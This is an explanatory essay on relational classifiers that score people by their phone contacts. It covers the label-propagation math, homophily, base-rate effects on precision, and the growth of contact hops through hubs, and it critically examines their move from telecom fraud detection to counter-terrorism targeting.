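# Guilt by association in relational classifiers and the drift of proxy features in targeting systems

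## Contact graphs, suspicion scores and the terms used

A relational classifier is a program that estimates which class a person belongs to from the classes or scores of that person's contacts. Telephone companies used such programs in the 1990s and 2000s to find fraudulent accounts, and researchers and intelligence agencies then applied related methods to the search for terrorists. The approach has two persistent weaknesses. It casts suspicion on people who have done nothing except know a suspect. The measurable traits used as proxies for the real target also shift over time, so a system can end up selecting people nobody meant it to select.

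In an invented example, a plumber named Idris makes few phone calls. Most go to a cousin, whom the authorities list as a member of an armed group, and to a shopkeeper who sells phone credit. The shopkeeper is not listed, but two listed men buy credit there and sometimes call the shop. A program flags Idris even though he has no part in the group.

The program works on a contact graph, a network in which people or phones are the nodes and calls, messages, meetings or shared places are the links. The cousin is a seed, a node whose label the program treats as known when scoring starts, and has a score of 1. The shopkeeper has no label, so the program estimates a score from the shop's callers, and the two listed men among them raise it to 0.2. Idris's score is roughly an average of his contacts' scores, with frequent contacts weighted more heavily. It is 0.6, and the operators have set the threshold,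 the score above which the program flags a person, at 0.5.

Guilt by association means raising someone's score because that person's contacts are under suspicion. In label propagation, the program does this repeatedly, updating every node's label or score from those of its neighbours. Each link counts as one hop, so Idris is one hop from his cousin and two hops, through the shop, from two men he has never met.

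A seed's label can rest on fairly little evidence. In the telephone-records programme that the US National Security Agency (NSA) ran after the attacks of September 11, 2001, analysts could use a number as a seed only after one of twenty-two designated officials found a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with terrorism, according to a government oversight text reposted by barnoldlaw (2014). Analysts could then follow contacts out to the third hop.

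Nodes in such a graph are usually selectors, which are identifiers, such as a phone number or SIM, that the system uses to stand for a person. The selector and the person often don't match. If Idris lends his phone to his brother, the graph records his brother's calls as his. Numbers also change hands. *Fraud Detection in Telecommunications* (Becker, Volinsky and Wilks, 2009) cites a count in which about 1 percent of phone numbers disappeared in a given week and a similar number of new ones appeared. The National Research Council's *Data Mining and Information Fusion* (2008) calls confusing one person's activities with another's "a crucial limitation to the analysis", and adds that a misdialled call might be enough to make someone a person of interest.

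### Why contacts are informative, and how little they prove

The method depends on homophily, the tendency of similar people to be in contact more often than dissimilar people. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviews decades of research and finds the pattern in marriage, friendship, work and even who appears together in public. In one US national sample, only 8 percent of adults who named two or more confidants named anyone of another race, less than a seventh of what random choice would produce. If members of an armed group likewise associate with one another more than with outsiders, a person who phones a member is more likely than a stranger to belong to the group.

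In *Communities of Interest*, Cortes, Pregibon and Volinsky (2001) followed 105 suspect accounts that they had passed to security staff at the telephone company AT&T. Investigators confirmed fraud more often when a suspect account had more known fraudulent accounts among its contacts, though the relationship was somewhat noisy.

A suspect's contact can be more likely than a stranger to have the trait a program is used to find and still be unlikely to have it. People acquire most of their contacts for reasons unrelated to that trait. McPherson and colleagues trace ties to family, geography and organisations. They distinguish baseline homophily, the similarity that comes from who is available to meet, from inbreeding homophily, any similarity beyond that. Idris rings his cousin because they are family and the shopkeeper because the shop is on his corner. He would have both links even if the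 armed group did not exist. Homophily also acts on many traits at once. Members of the group may share a religion, a home village and a trade with thousands of non-members, so a score built from contacts will tend to rise for those people too.

The link to the shopkeeper carries even less information than the link to the cousin, because half the neighbourhood is linked to the shopkeeper too. Cortes and colleagues had the same problem when they compared the calling circles of two accounts to see whether the same person used both. Many circles shared telemarketers and widely advertised customer-service numbers, and a shared number was informative only if few other people used it. For most purposes they kept only the nine strongest links in each direction, which also helped keep misdialled calls out of the graph.

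A program can be right more often than chance and still be wrong about most of the people it picks. Suppose Idris's street has 100 adults, 5 of whom belong to the armed group. Those 5 are the positive class, the people the system is meant to find. The program flags 10 people, called the flagged group, of whom 4 are members and 6, including Idris, are not.

| Term | Meaning | On Idris's street |
|---|---|---|
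| Base rate | Share of the whole population that truly belongs to the positive class | 5 in 100 |
| False alarm rate | Share of people outside the positive class whom the program flags | 6 in 95, about 6 percent |
| Precision | Share of flagged people who truly belong to the positive class | 4 in 10 |

Even with a false alarm rate of only 6 percent, most of the names on the list are wrong, and that share grows as the positive class gets rarer.

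Filling in that table requires knowing who the five members are. Operators usually know a few members and nothing certain about everyone else. Training a program on some known positives and a large group whose labels are unknown is called positive-unlabelled learning. The National Research Council knew of no data set of correctly labelled terrorists and non-terrorists on which anyone could develop or test a method.

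### Suspicion by contact and suspicion by resemblance

Idris came under suspicion by contact because he has links to a suspect. His neighbour Lena, who drives a delivery van, knows no suspect. But she makes the same trip between two cities every week, switches SIMs on the way and turns her phone off for hours, as the armed group's couriers do. A program that compares behaviour may flag her for suspicion by resemblance. Deleting every link to a suspect from the data would clear Idris but would not change Lena's score. Relatives and shopkeepers are exposed to mistaken suspicion by contact, while drivers and travelling traders are exposed to mistaken suspicion by resemblance.

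Official documents distinguish between following a chain of contacts and searching for similar phone use. A 2015 report of the US House of Representatives, quoted in emptywheel's *NSA Privacy Officer Rebecca Richards Explains What Connection Chaining Is* (2016), specifies that a hop does not include someone who merely has "similar calling patterns as the seed". NSA slides from June 2012, leaked and published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describe a search for such similarities. Analysts started with a handful of couriers' selectors and searched about 55 million selectors in Pakistan for "different people using phones in similar ways", without following any chain of calls from the known couriers.

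A pattern of life is a record of someone's routine movements, contacts and habits, from which analysts infer who the person is or what they do. The inference can rest on contact with a suspect, resemblance to one, or both. A companion set of leaked slides from The Intercept lists queries that combine the two, to find people who travel regularly between Peshawar and Lahore and who also are one or two hops from a suspect, often swap handsets or often switch them off. Someone who sees only the resulting list cannot tell whether a person is on it because of a relative or because of a travel routine. The two signals are also not independent. Cousins who phone each other may travel together, in which case contact and resemblance record the same family tie twice.

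The usefulness of each inference depends heavily on where the search begins. The National Research Council distinguishes subject-based data mining, which starts from a known suspect and looks up contacts, travel and money, from pattern-based data mining, which looks for telling combinations of behaviour. It expected subject-based mining to be very useful, but expected little from pattern searches with neither a starting person nor labelled examples, because ordinary people constantly do unusual things. The courier search falls between these cases because it looked for a pattern drawn from a few known people.

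The best argument for following contacts beyond the first hop is that doing so can reveal go-betweens. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) gives the example of a man, A, who talks to B, who talks to a senior terrorist leader, C. Investigators know about A and C but have never heard of B. One hop from A shows only a call to an unknown number, but a second hop shows that A and C may be communicating through B. Following contacts this way also brings in a large amount of other data. PCLOB reports that in one year, 14 court orders on seeds associated with international terrorism produced 434 million records, an unknown number of them duplicates, on more than 19 million phone numbers. That is over 1.3 million numbers per order. The government collected these records without flagging everyone in them, but a program that scores people by their contacts could score them all.

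### Specifications, proxy features and drift

A specification is the stated definition of whom the system should find, plus the seeds, features and threshold used to find them. For Idris's street, it might be to find members of the armed group by starting from forty listed phones, scoring people by their calls, and flagging everyone above 0.5.

Many of the traits a specification names cannot be observed directly, so designers use a proxy feature, a measurable trait that stands in for the one that matters. For example, a program that cannot measure secrecy may count SIM changes instead, and so flag a trader who keeps a SIM for each network to save on charges.

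Specification drift is a change in whom the system selects while its name and authorisation stay the same. If operators add the group's payroll clerks to the seeds of a program approved for finding the group's fighters, the program will begin to flag people who know clerks or behave like them. Lowering the threshold can have the same effect. Idris, who scores 0.6, would not have been listed under last year's threshold of 0.7, but he is on the list this year because someone lowered it to 0.5.

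Some change in a system's features is necessary. Fawcett and Provost (1997), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, argued that fraud systems have to adapt because fraudsters keep changing their methods, and that a detector tuned by hand may be out of date by the time it is ready. Adding features to keep tracking the same target is maintenance. Change becomes a problem when the system selects a different population that nobody with the authority to approve it has looked at.

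### From telephone fraud to counter-terrorism

Fawcett and Provost worked for the telephone company NYNEX on cloning, in which a thief programs a customer's identification numbers into another phone and the customer gets the bill. One existing technique, dialed digit analysis, kept a database of phone numbers that thieves had called and raised an alarm when a customer's account called enough of them. The alarm meant that a thief might be using the account. It did not mean that the account's owner, who was normally the victim, was associated with thieves.

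AT&T used an inference closer to the modern one. Cortes and colleagues mapped the contact circle of every new account a week after it opened, marked the nodes that security staff had already labelled as fraudulent, and ranked the new accounts by how much fraud surrounded them. Becker and colleagues describe a typical target: operators of adult chat lines who obtained toll-free numbers by posing as flower shops or candy stores, left the bill unpaid and started again under another name. AT&T found the next line by watching the people who had called the old one, and built a "guilt by association" module on this idea. The researchers acknowledged that these callers were not necessarily fraudsters. AT&T also used resemblance, comparing each call with the customer's usual behaviour and with a generic profile of fraud.

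AT&T's analysts treated the resulting alerts as clues. A person investigated each case before the company cut anyone off, so some false alarms were acceptable. The company used the results to tune the detectors.

Social-network analysis soon moved into counter-terrorism. Total Information Awareness, a US research programme of the early 2000s, included tools for it, according to the National Academies. Macskassy and Provost (2007), in *Classification in Networked Data*, listed counter-terrorism alongside fraud detection as a use for relational classifiers, and proposed ranking people in communication or surveillance networks by their estimated likelihood of being malicious. According to Princeton CITP's *AT&T Explains Guilt by Association*, documents studied by The New York Times showed that the FBI had asked several phone companies for "communities of interest" analysis of Americans' calls.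 Verizon replied that it had no such technology.

The method worked for fraud detection under conditions that targeting does not share. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) observes that commercial fraud detection runs on highly structured databases and improves through constant use, while terrorists are few and take trouble to hide. It judged the automated identification of terrorists infeasible and found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the programs then in use. Algorithms have improved a great deal since 2008, but a better algorithm does not supply more confirmed cases, which are still scarce. A fraud team learns within weeks whether an account was fraudulent, but an army may never find out whether the score behind a lethal strike was right.

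### Evidence about military systems

Public knowledge of military use comes from leaked documents, anonymous testimony, official statements and investigations of particular strikes. Leaked documents can contain the builders' own figures, but they tend to cover only part of a project at one moment, and evidence that a system was tested does not prove that it was used. Readers can easily infer more than a document supports. For example, a commentary summarised in Benton's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* drew on the leaked courier slides, which list error rates and ranked selectors but record no deaths.

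Testimony can describe what operators did with a score, which slides rarely show, but outsiders can seldom check an anonymous source's position or motives. An official statement commits a government to a claim that later evidence can contradict. But the government has an interest in the matter, and the exact wording is important. It can truthfully deny that a program "selects targets" even if the program ranks people for officers who do. Strike investigations can establish who died and where, but rarely which call or score led to the choice of target.

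Police lists of supposed gang members are better documented, because auditors have inspected some of them, but police forces differ from armies and have different powers. Theory and controlled experiments can show how errors spread under stated assumptions, but not whether a given army's system meets those assumptions. A claim about a military system is strongest when different kinds of sources support it independently. Articles that all rely on the same slides count as a single source.

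## How suspicion spreads from one person to the next

The program that flagged Idris averages his contacts' scores, a method that Macskassy and Provost call the weighted-vote relational neighbour classifier. With only two classes, it comes down to one line:

sᵢ = (1/Z) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ

Here sᵢ is the score of person i, and the sum runs over i's direct contacts j. The weight wᵢⱼ measures the strength of the link between i and j, for example the number of calls. Z is the total of those weights, and dividing by it keeps every score between 0 and 1. If Idris had ten calls with his cousin, who scores 1, and ten with the shopkeeper, who scores 0.2, his score would be (10 × 1 + 10 × 0.2) / 20 = 0.6. Ten more calls with his cousin would raise it to about 0.73.

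The formula uses no information about Idris himself. It assumes homophily rather than estimating from data how members and non-members associate. Macskassy and Provost ignore the direction of a link, so a call from a suspect to Idris counts as much as a call from Idris to the suspect.

The formula is circular when contacts have no label. Idris's score depends on the shopkeeper's, and the shopkeeper's depends on the scores of everyone who calls the shop, including Idris. Macskassy and Provost deal with this by relaxation labelling, a form of label propagation that starts from an estimate for every unlabelled person and updates all the scores at once in each round. In early runs the scores sometimes swung back and forth without settling. Two people who call only each other, one starting at 1 and the other at 0, would swap scores forever. The remedy was to mix each new average with the person's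 old score:

sᵢ(t+1) = βₜ₊₁ · mᵢ(t) + (1 − βₜ₊₁) · sᵢ(t)

In this update, t counts the rounds, sᵢ(t) is the person's score after round t, and mᵢ(t) is the weighted average of their contacts' scores at that point. The step size β sets how far the score moves towards the average. It starts at 1 and shrinks each round by a constant factor α (βₜ₊₁ = α · βₜ). Macskassy and Provost set α to 0.99 and ran 99 rounds, after which the contacts' average still had a weight of about 0.37. Seeds keep their labels throughout. Accuracy often levelled off within 20 rounds and hardly depended on α when α was between 0.9 and 1. With smaller values, contacts could lose their influence too early, which hurt accuracy most when there were few initial labels.

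### A chain worked by hand

In a line of four people, S talks to A, A talks to B, and B talks to C. S is a seed with a score of 1, and the others start at 0. All links have equal weight, and the program uses plain averaging with no shrinking step.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
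| 20 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Settled | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The settled scores follow from three equations. C's only contact is B, so C = B. B is the average of A and C, and since C = B, B must equal A. A is the average of 1 and B, and since B = A, A must be 1. C, who is three hops from the seed and has never spoken to S or A, ends up with the same score as the seed.

With a threshold of 0.5, the flagged group depends on when the program stops, even though nobody makes a new call between rounds. The group contains only A after three rounds, A and B after six, and all three after seven.

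If C has a second contact, N, who is known to be innocent and whose score is fixed at 0, the equations become A = (1 + B)/2, B = (A + C)/2 and C = (B + 0)/2, and the scores settle at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Suspicion now fades with distance from S, but only because N is at the other end of the chain. If N talks to A instead of C, all three people settle at 0.5. B and C are then connected to S and N only through A, so they take on A's full score, however many hops they are from the seed.

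### Why guilty seeds alone push everyone to 1

The result for the chain holds for any finite graph in which every person has a route to a seed, provided that all seeds score 1 and the program uses plain averaging. Suppose the scores have settled, and let m be the lowest. If m were below 1, anyone with that score would be unlabelled, so their score would be the average of their contacts' scores. None of those contacts can score below m, so the average can equal m only if they all score exactly m. By the same reasoning, those contacts' own contacts must also score m, and so on along the route to a seed. But the seed scores 1, so m must be 1 and everyone scores 1.

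The scores do reach that state if the unlabelled people start at 0. The first round can only raise scores, and raising some scores never lowers anyone's average, so scores never fall in later rounds. Since they also cannot exceed 1, they must settle, and the only value they can settle at is 1.

In *Empirical Comparison of "Hard" and "Soft" Label Propagation for Relational Classification*, Galstyan and Cohen fixed the scores of a few known members at 1, started everyone else at 0 and averaged repeatedly. Since the average score in the whole graph climbs towards 1, they stopped once it passed 0.9. They found that the final ranking was not sensitive to where they stopped. That makes sense for a late stopping point, because by then each round shrinks every score's gap below 1 by roughly the same factor, which preserves the ranking. But the scores keep rising, so more people pass a fixed threshold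 the longer the program runs.

The shrinking step size in relaxation labelling does not remove the problem. On the chain without N, A, B and C all score above 0.999 after 99 rounds with α at 0.99. With α at 0.9, the step shrinks so fast that the scores stop changing at about 0.82, 0.69 and 0.64. The evidence against each person is the same in both runs, and the scores differ only because of α, a setting chosen to make the calculation settle.

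A random walk gives another way to see why. The walk starts at a person and repeatedly moves to a random contact, favouring stronger links. Macskassy and Provost describe the score of a phone account as the probability that such a walk reaches a known fraudulent account before a known legitimate one. This works because the chance of reaching a guilty seed first is the average of that chance over the possible next steps, which is the relational neighbour formula. In the chain with N, B is equally far from both ends, so the chance is 0.5. Without N, the walk can stop only at S, and on a finite connected graph it is certain to get there eventually.

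Operators who have a list of members but no list of confirmed non-members, a situation known as positive-unlabelled learning, therefore lack the labels that would hold scores down. Even with both kinds of seed, A's 0.75 is a probability about where a walk ends, not a 75 percent chance that A belongs to the group. Galstyan and Cohen caution that the scores in their own model cannot be interpreted as probabilities. To turn a score into a probability of membership, someone would have to check what share of people with that score are members.

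### Damping and the order of the list

Damping keeps scores below 1 by reducing suspicion at every hop. If the program halves each average in the chain without N, the equations become A = (1 + B)/4, B = (A + C)/4 and C = B/2. The scores settle at about 0.27 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.04 for C. The random walk now has a one-half probability of stopping before each step, and a score is the chance that the walk reaches S before it stops.

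Someone has to choose the damping factor, and the choice affects who gets flagged. With a threshold of 0.5, the program flags nobody if it halves each average. If it multiplies each average by 0.9, the scores are 0.68, 0.52 and 0.46, and it flags A and B. At 0.95, the scores are 0.81, 0.70 and 0.66, and it flags all three.

Damping can also change the order of the list. Suppose Omar is the first person in a long line leading away from a seed. Half his calls are with the seed and half are with the next person in the line. Petra has never spoken to a seed, and her only contact is a man who divides his calls equally among Petra and nine seeds. When each average is multiplied by 0.5, Omar scores 0.27 and Petra 0.23. When the factor is 0.95, Omar scores 0.72 and Petra 0.89. Heavy damping favours direct contact with a suspect, while light damping favours membership of a circle in which suspects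 are common. Stopping undamped averaging early can change the order in a similar way. Omar leads by 0.5 to 0 after one round, but Petra leads by 0.9 to 0.5 after two.

A common variant pulls scores back towards their starting values. *Graph-based semi-supervised learning for relational networks* (Peel, 2016) describes a version in which each new score takes a share α from the contacts and the remaining 1 − α from the starting label, so the original evidence stays in the calculation. Unlike the shrinking factor in relaxation labelling, α is fixed. A larger α lets labels spread further.

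### Passing on labels instead of scores

A program can also turn scores into labels as it goes. Galstyan and Cohen's hard-label method calculates what fraction of each unlabelled person's contacts already have the guilty label, and gives that label to whoever has the highest fraction. It then repeats the step with the enlarged group, and never withdraws a label. On the chain with N, the method labels A in the first round, B in the second and C in the third. C, who scores only 0.25 under averaging, now has the same label as S and would count as much as S in the labelling of any further contacts.

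Galstyan and Cohen found that, surprisingly, passing on hard labels sometimes works better than passing on scores. They built artificial networks of 200 members and 2,000 others, with 40 members known at the start. When members had on average five links to one another and five to outsiders, the two methods ranked people almost equally well. A randomly chosen member outranked a randomly chosen non-member 97 percent of the time with hard labels and 95 percent with scores. The gap was much wider near the top of the list. At a false alarm rate of about 5 percent, the share of members found was up to about 30 percentage points higher with hard labels. This advantage disappeared when members had fifteen links to outsiders for every five to one another. On a real network of 4,025 computer-science papers, passing on scores was usually better as long as the starting labels were correct.

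Macskassy and Provost found a clearer advantage for scores. They compared relaxation labelling with iterative classification, which gives every person the most likely label in each round and can change it in later rounds. They measured how much each method reduced the error from always guessing the most common class. With 10 percent of labels known, relaxation labelling reduced that error by about 8 percent on average, while iterative classification did not reduce it. With 90 percent known, both reduced it by about half.

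The two hard-label methods may disagree because Galstyan and Cohen's labels only the most strongly connected people in each round, while iterative classification also assigns labels based on weak guesses. In a targeting system, officers can produce the same effect as hard labels by adding flagged people to the list of known suspects and running the program again. A score of 0.6 then becomes a 1, even if the program itself passes on only scores.

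### Three methods and one kind of equation

Computer scientists developed guilt by association through several approaches. *Unifying Guilt-by-Association Approaches*, by Koutra, Ke and colleagues (2011), compared three of the best-known methods and proved that they lead to a similar matrix problem. Koutra's thesis, *Exploring and Making Sense of Large Graphs* (2015), gives the full proofs.

Random walk with restart, the method behind Google's PageRank, starts a walker at the seeds. At each step the walker follows a link with probability c or jumps back to a seed with probability 1 − c, and a person's score is the share of time the walker spends at their node. Semi-supervised learning trains on labelled and unlabelled cases together. The version Koutra studied assigns scores that differ as little as possible between linked people while staying close to the starting labels. In belief propagation,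 each node sends each neighbour a message about which class that neighbour probably belongs to, based on the messages from its other neighbours, and then multiplies the messages it receives.

In the equations, W is the table of links, with a 1 wherever two people are in contact, and D is the table with each person's number of contacts on its diagonal. I is the identity matrix, y holds the starting scores and x holds the final ones. The numbers g, p and q express how much linked people are expected to resemble each other. The last three columns give each person's score, as a fraction of the seed's, when each equation is applied to the chain without N.

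| Method | Equation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with restart, c = 0.5 | (I − cWD⁻¹)x = (1 − c)y | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Semi-supervised learning, g = 1 | (I + g(D − W))x = y | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Belief propagation, simplified | (I + pD − qW)x = y | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The last row assumes that a member's contact has a 60 percent chance of being a member, and its scores measure how far each person's chance of membership is from 50 percent. Each equation combines the known labels with the table of links and gives everyone's score at once. Each also includes damping, either the walker's jumps back to the seeds or a pull towards the starting values, so none of them raises every score in the chain to 1.

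The methods still differ despite the theorem. Koutra proves that random walks and semi-supervised learning can give exactly the same scores when everyone has the same number of contacts d and the settings match, with g = c / ((1 − c)d). Belief propagation fits the pattern only approximately, and only while all beliefs stay close to an even chance. Its original form can also handle networks where linked people tend to differ, which the other two methods cannot.

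The condition about equal numbers of contacts matters for people like the shopkeeper. Averaging dilutes a suspect's call among all the shop's other calls, but a walker who sets out from a seed passes through busy places often, so the same shop can score high because it has many links. The chain shows a small version of this effect, since A and B have two links each while S and C have one. Halving A's and B's figures in the first row and leaving C's unchanged gives 0.27, 0.08 and 0.04, which are the damped averages.

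If an analyst runs two of these methods on the same graph and both flag Idris, their agreement is weak confirmation at best, because both methods use the same seeds and links in much the same way.

### Why scoring people jointly often works

Researchers adopted these methods because they often predict better than methods that judge each case separately. *Why Collective Inference Improves Relational Classification*, by Jensen, Neville and Gallagher (2004), set out to explain why. Collective inference means estimating the unknown labels of linked cases together, so that each estimate can inform the others. One of their tests used 1,243 yeast genes and 1,734 known interactions between the proteins those genes produce. The task was to predict which of 15 locations in the cell each gene belonged to.

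| Information used for each gene | Features | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its own functions | 13 | 44.6% |
| Its own functions and its neighbours' | 26 | 43.9% |
| The same, plus functions two links away | 39 | 45.5% |
| Its own functions and its neighbours' estimated locations | 14 | 30.6% |

Adding raw facts about neighbours hardly helped, and adding facts about the neighbours' neighbours made the predictions slightly worse. Adding a single feature, the neighbours' estimated class, cut the error by almost a third. Jensen and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of quantities a model has to learn. A model needs data to estimate the effect of each new feature, and with limited data the estimates become unreliable. A neighbour's estimated class summarises that neighbour's own features in one number and, through the neighbour's neighbours, brings in information from further away.

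In simulated data with no correlation between linked cases, joint inference did no worse than classifying each case alone. It helped most when few labels were known, because a case whose neighbours are already labelled gains little from estimates of their labels. This makes the method attractive to an intelligence agency, which typically has a large graph and very few labels.

Macskassy and Provost found that links and labels can carry a lot of information even with no other facts about the cases. They tested twelve data sets of films, research papers, web pages and companies. When most labels were known, the better methods cut the error by more than half on most of the data sets. The simple relational neighbour formula did especially well when fewer than half the labels were known, while methods that learn how the classes connect did better when more than half were known.

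These results support the general idea more than its use on suspects. Macskassy and Provost drew their known labels at random from every class, so the program always had confirmed examples of each, and the links came from sources such as citations and shared production companies. A list of suspects is not a random sample of an armed group, and it usually comes with no matching list of cleared people. The experiments show that spreading labels through a network can be useful when the starting labels are representative, but not how far suspicion should spread from a few names that investigators happened to find.

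### Graph neural networks

Most current systems for learning from networks are graph neural networks, which extend the same averaging step. Each node has a list of numbers describing it. Each layer combines the lists of a node's neighbours and uses the result to update the node's own list. After two layers, a node's list reflects every node within two links of it.

*Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) fits more than 200 designs into one formula that separates where information moves from what moves, which makes the similarities between designs easy to see. One widely used design, GraphSAGE-Mean, takes the plain average over a node's neighbours, joins it to the node's own feature list and applies learned weights to both together. Another, APPNP, makes a prediction for each node from its own features, then spreads those predictions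 with a damped walk like the one in Koutra's comparison.

For Idris, such a network could use how often he calls, when he travels and how many SIMs he uses, and the same facts about his contacts. It could learn from past cases that a cousin matters less than a daily caller, or that a shop with many customers barely matters, so it combines suspicion by contact with suspicion by resemblance. Designers normally train it on labelled examples of each class rather than fixing the seeds' scores at 1, so the proof about guilty seeds does not directly apply.

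A related problem, called over-smoothing, arises when a graph neural network has many layers. Repeated averaging makes the nodes' lists of values more and more alike until the network can no longer tell the nodes apart. In *Position*, Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026) measured this on Cora, a standard network of research papers. A basic graph neural network classified 77.1 percent of papers correctly with two layers but only 31.9 percent with sixteen. A design that mixes each node's starting values back in at every layer, much as damping does, still classified 75.6 percent correctly with sixteen layers.

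Kormann and colleagues nevertheless argue that over-smoothing matters less in practice than the amount of research on it suggests. Even designs that avoid it rarely improved much with more layers. The researchers suspect that in most tasks the useful information lies within a few hops and that distant nodes mainly add noise. If that is also true of contact graphs, following suspicion across many hops would add names but little evidence. However, their tests used standard benchmarks such as citation networks, so the results are not direct evidence about armed groups.

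Graph neural networks also keep much of the old dependence on homophily. *Adapting to Heterophilic Graph Data with Structure-Guided Neighbor Discovery* (2025) describes how many of them make the representations of linked nodes more similar, which helps when those nodes share a class. But *Limits of message passing for node classification* (2025) points to cases in which such networks perform well even though neighbours usually belong to different classes. A network can learn that contact with one class suggests membership of the other if it has enough labelled examples. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) still treats label propagation as a simple and effective baseline where homophily is strong.

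The relational neighbour formula cannot adapt like this. Macskassy and Provost give the worst case, a network in which every link joins people of opposite classes. Even if everyone else's class were known, the formula would misclassify the remaining person every time. An armed group whose members avoid phoning one another and talk mostly to outsiders would come close to this case. Peel proposes skipping direct contacts and passing labels to the contacts of contacts, since two people who deal with the same third parties may play the same role. On Idris's street, this method would pass suspicion directly between customers of the shop.

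The strength of homophily can also be hard to judge when the positive class is rare. Suppose 5 of the 100 adults on the street are members and everyone calls everyone else at random. About 90 percent of the links would still join two people of the same class, almost always two non-members. A common measure of homophily, the share of links within a class, would therefore be high even though knowing a contact's class would reveal nothing about a person's own. *ASEHybrid* (2026) avoids this by using a measure called label informativeness, which is 0 when a neighbour's class carries no information about a person's own and 1 when it fully determines it. This measure tracks the performance of graph neural networks much more closely than homophily alone. To compute it for a contact graph, an agency would need to know the true class of the people at both ends of many links.

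## Why the flagged group grows

A flagged group can grow and far outnumber the real members without any change to the specification. One reason is that members are rare. Suppose a program screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 belong to the armed group. It detects 90 percent of the members and has a false alarm rate of 1 percent, so it flags 900 members and 9,990 of the 999,000 other people. The flagged group is almost eleven times the size of the armed group, and the program's precision is 900 / 10,890, or about 8 percent.

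With base rate b, detection rate d and false alarm rate f, the general formula is:

precision = db / (db + f(1 − b))

When b is very small, precision depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate. Finding all 1,000 members would raise precision to only 9 percent, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise it to 47 percent.

The number of false alarms depends on how many people the program screens, not on the size of the armed group. If the agency adds 9 million phone users from regions where the group has no members, the program flags about 90,000 more people, none of them members. Across the 55 million selectors in the leaked courier slides, a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent would mean about 5,500 false alarms. If police arrest half the armed group's members, the flagged group shrinks only from 10,890 people to 10,440, and precision drops to about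 4 percent.

Repeated screening makes the list grow if operators never remove names. If each monthly screening flagged 1 percent of non-members at random, about 113,500 of them would be on the list after a year. Real growth would be slower, because the same habits and contacts would trigger many of the same false alarms each month.

### How far three hops reach

Screening only the people near a suspect should help, since homophily makes members more common there. But the number of people rises quickly with each hop. If everyone has 50 contacts and nobody is reached by more than one path, the first hop from a suspect reaches 50 people. Each of them adds 49 new people, because one of their 50 links leads back. The second hop therefore adds 2,450 people and the third adds 120,050, for a total of 122,550 over three hops.

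Suppose 50 of the 2,500 people within two hops are members, and 150 of the 122,550 within three. The program described above would have a precision of about 65 percent within two hops, but only 10 percent within three. Both figures are based on a false alarm rate of 1 percent, but guilt by association raises that rate for people near a suspect, so the actual precision would be lower.

People's contacts often know each other, which reduces the number of people within three hops. If the count already includes 20 of each person's other 49 contacts, three hops cover 43,550 people, about a third as many as there would be without overlap.

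The flagged group grows faster when the network contains hubs, which are nodes with a very large number of links, such as a shop, a clinic or a journalist. A clinic with 2,000 contacts is at the end of 2,000 links, so following a random link is much more likely to lead there than picking a phone number at random. Suppose one phone number in every thousand belongs to such a clinic and all the others have 50 contacts. The average phone number then has 52 contacts, but the one at the end of a randomly chosen link has 125 on average. Before allowing for overlap, a seed with 50 contacts would reach about 6,200 people at the second hop, compared with 2,450 if every phone number had 50 contacts.

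On average, people's friends have more friends than they do, an effect called the friendship paradox. Public health researchers have used it deliberately. In the trial described in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, researchers in one group of villages first gave chlorine or multivitamins to friends nominated by randomly chosen villagers.

Phone records contain hubs, numbers that connect many people whether or not they know each other. *MetaPhone*, co-written by Mutchler (2013), analyzed phone logs from hundreds of volunteers and found that only one pair of them had called each other. Yet over 90 percent belonged to a single connected network, and on average each was two hops from more than 10 percent of the others in it. T-Mobile's voicemail number alone linked 17.5 percent of the participants. Spam callers and the shared numbers used for Skype calls also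 linked strangers.

Estimates of the NSA's reach vary widely, partly because of how they treat hubs. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) assumed that each number had 75 new contacts. A presidential review board assumed 100 contacts, according to PBS. In a 2016 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell instead extrapolated from the call and text records of more than 800 volunteers (Stanford News, *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information*, 2016).

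| Source of the figure | Basis | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | 75 new contacts at each step | 5,625 | More than 420,000 |
| President's review board | 100 contacts each | 10,000 | – |
| Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell | Volunteers' phone records | About 25,000 | Most of the US population |
| PCLOB, on orders in 2018 | Numbers actually collected | More than 1.3 million per order | – |

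Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016) explains that the 25,000 in the third row assumes the removal of national hubs and a shorter retention period for records. The three-hop result is for the rules in force until 2013. Mutchler told Hines, in *Study Reveals Exactly How Easy It Is for the NSA to Spy*, that hubs make limits on hops "mostly useless" unless someone removes them first.

The 2018 figure is far higher than the estimates. If everyone had the same number of contacts and none overlapped, each person would need well over 1,000 contacts to reach 1.3 million numbers in two hops. PCLOB thought it reasonable to assume that most of the numbers were second-hop contacts, and hubs plausibly explain why there were so many.

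Reach grows sharply with the number of hops. In *Detrimental network effects in privacy*, Houssiau, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2023) analysed a month of records from a real phone network of 1.4 million people. Starting from a random 0.01 percent of phones, or about 140, an agency could observe 18.6 percent of the network's communications under a two-hop rule and 86.6 percent under a three-hop rule. In artificial networks with similar numbers of nodes and links, hubs made more of the network observable, while tightly knit clusters limited how far the exposure spread.

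Removing a hub is easy when it is a voicemail service but harder when it is a person. A program that discards every busy number might remove the shopkeeper, but also the go-betweens that second-hop searches are meant to find.

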